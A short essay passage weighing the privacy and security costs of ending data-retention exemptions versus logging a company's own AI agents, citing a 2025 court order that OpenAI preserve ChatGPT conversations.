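A company can't always keep its promise to delete records, either. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had not stored their conversations.

Ending some AI exemptions would do much more harm than ending others. If a company ended zero data retention, patients, bank customers and people seeking legal advice would lose privacy, and few of them would have had any part in the decision. Logging the company's own agents on its own computers would mostly expose its code and some of its employees' work. The company has already accepted that kind of exposure with its email, and employees can still discuss medical problems where they aren't logged. But a complete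 log of how a company builds and secures its models would be very valuable to a thief, so the company would have to guard it about as carefully as the models.
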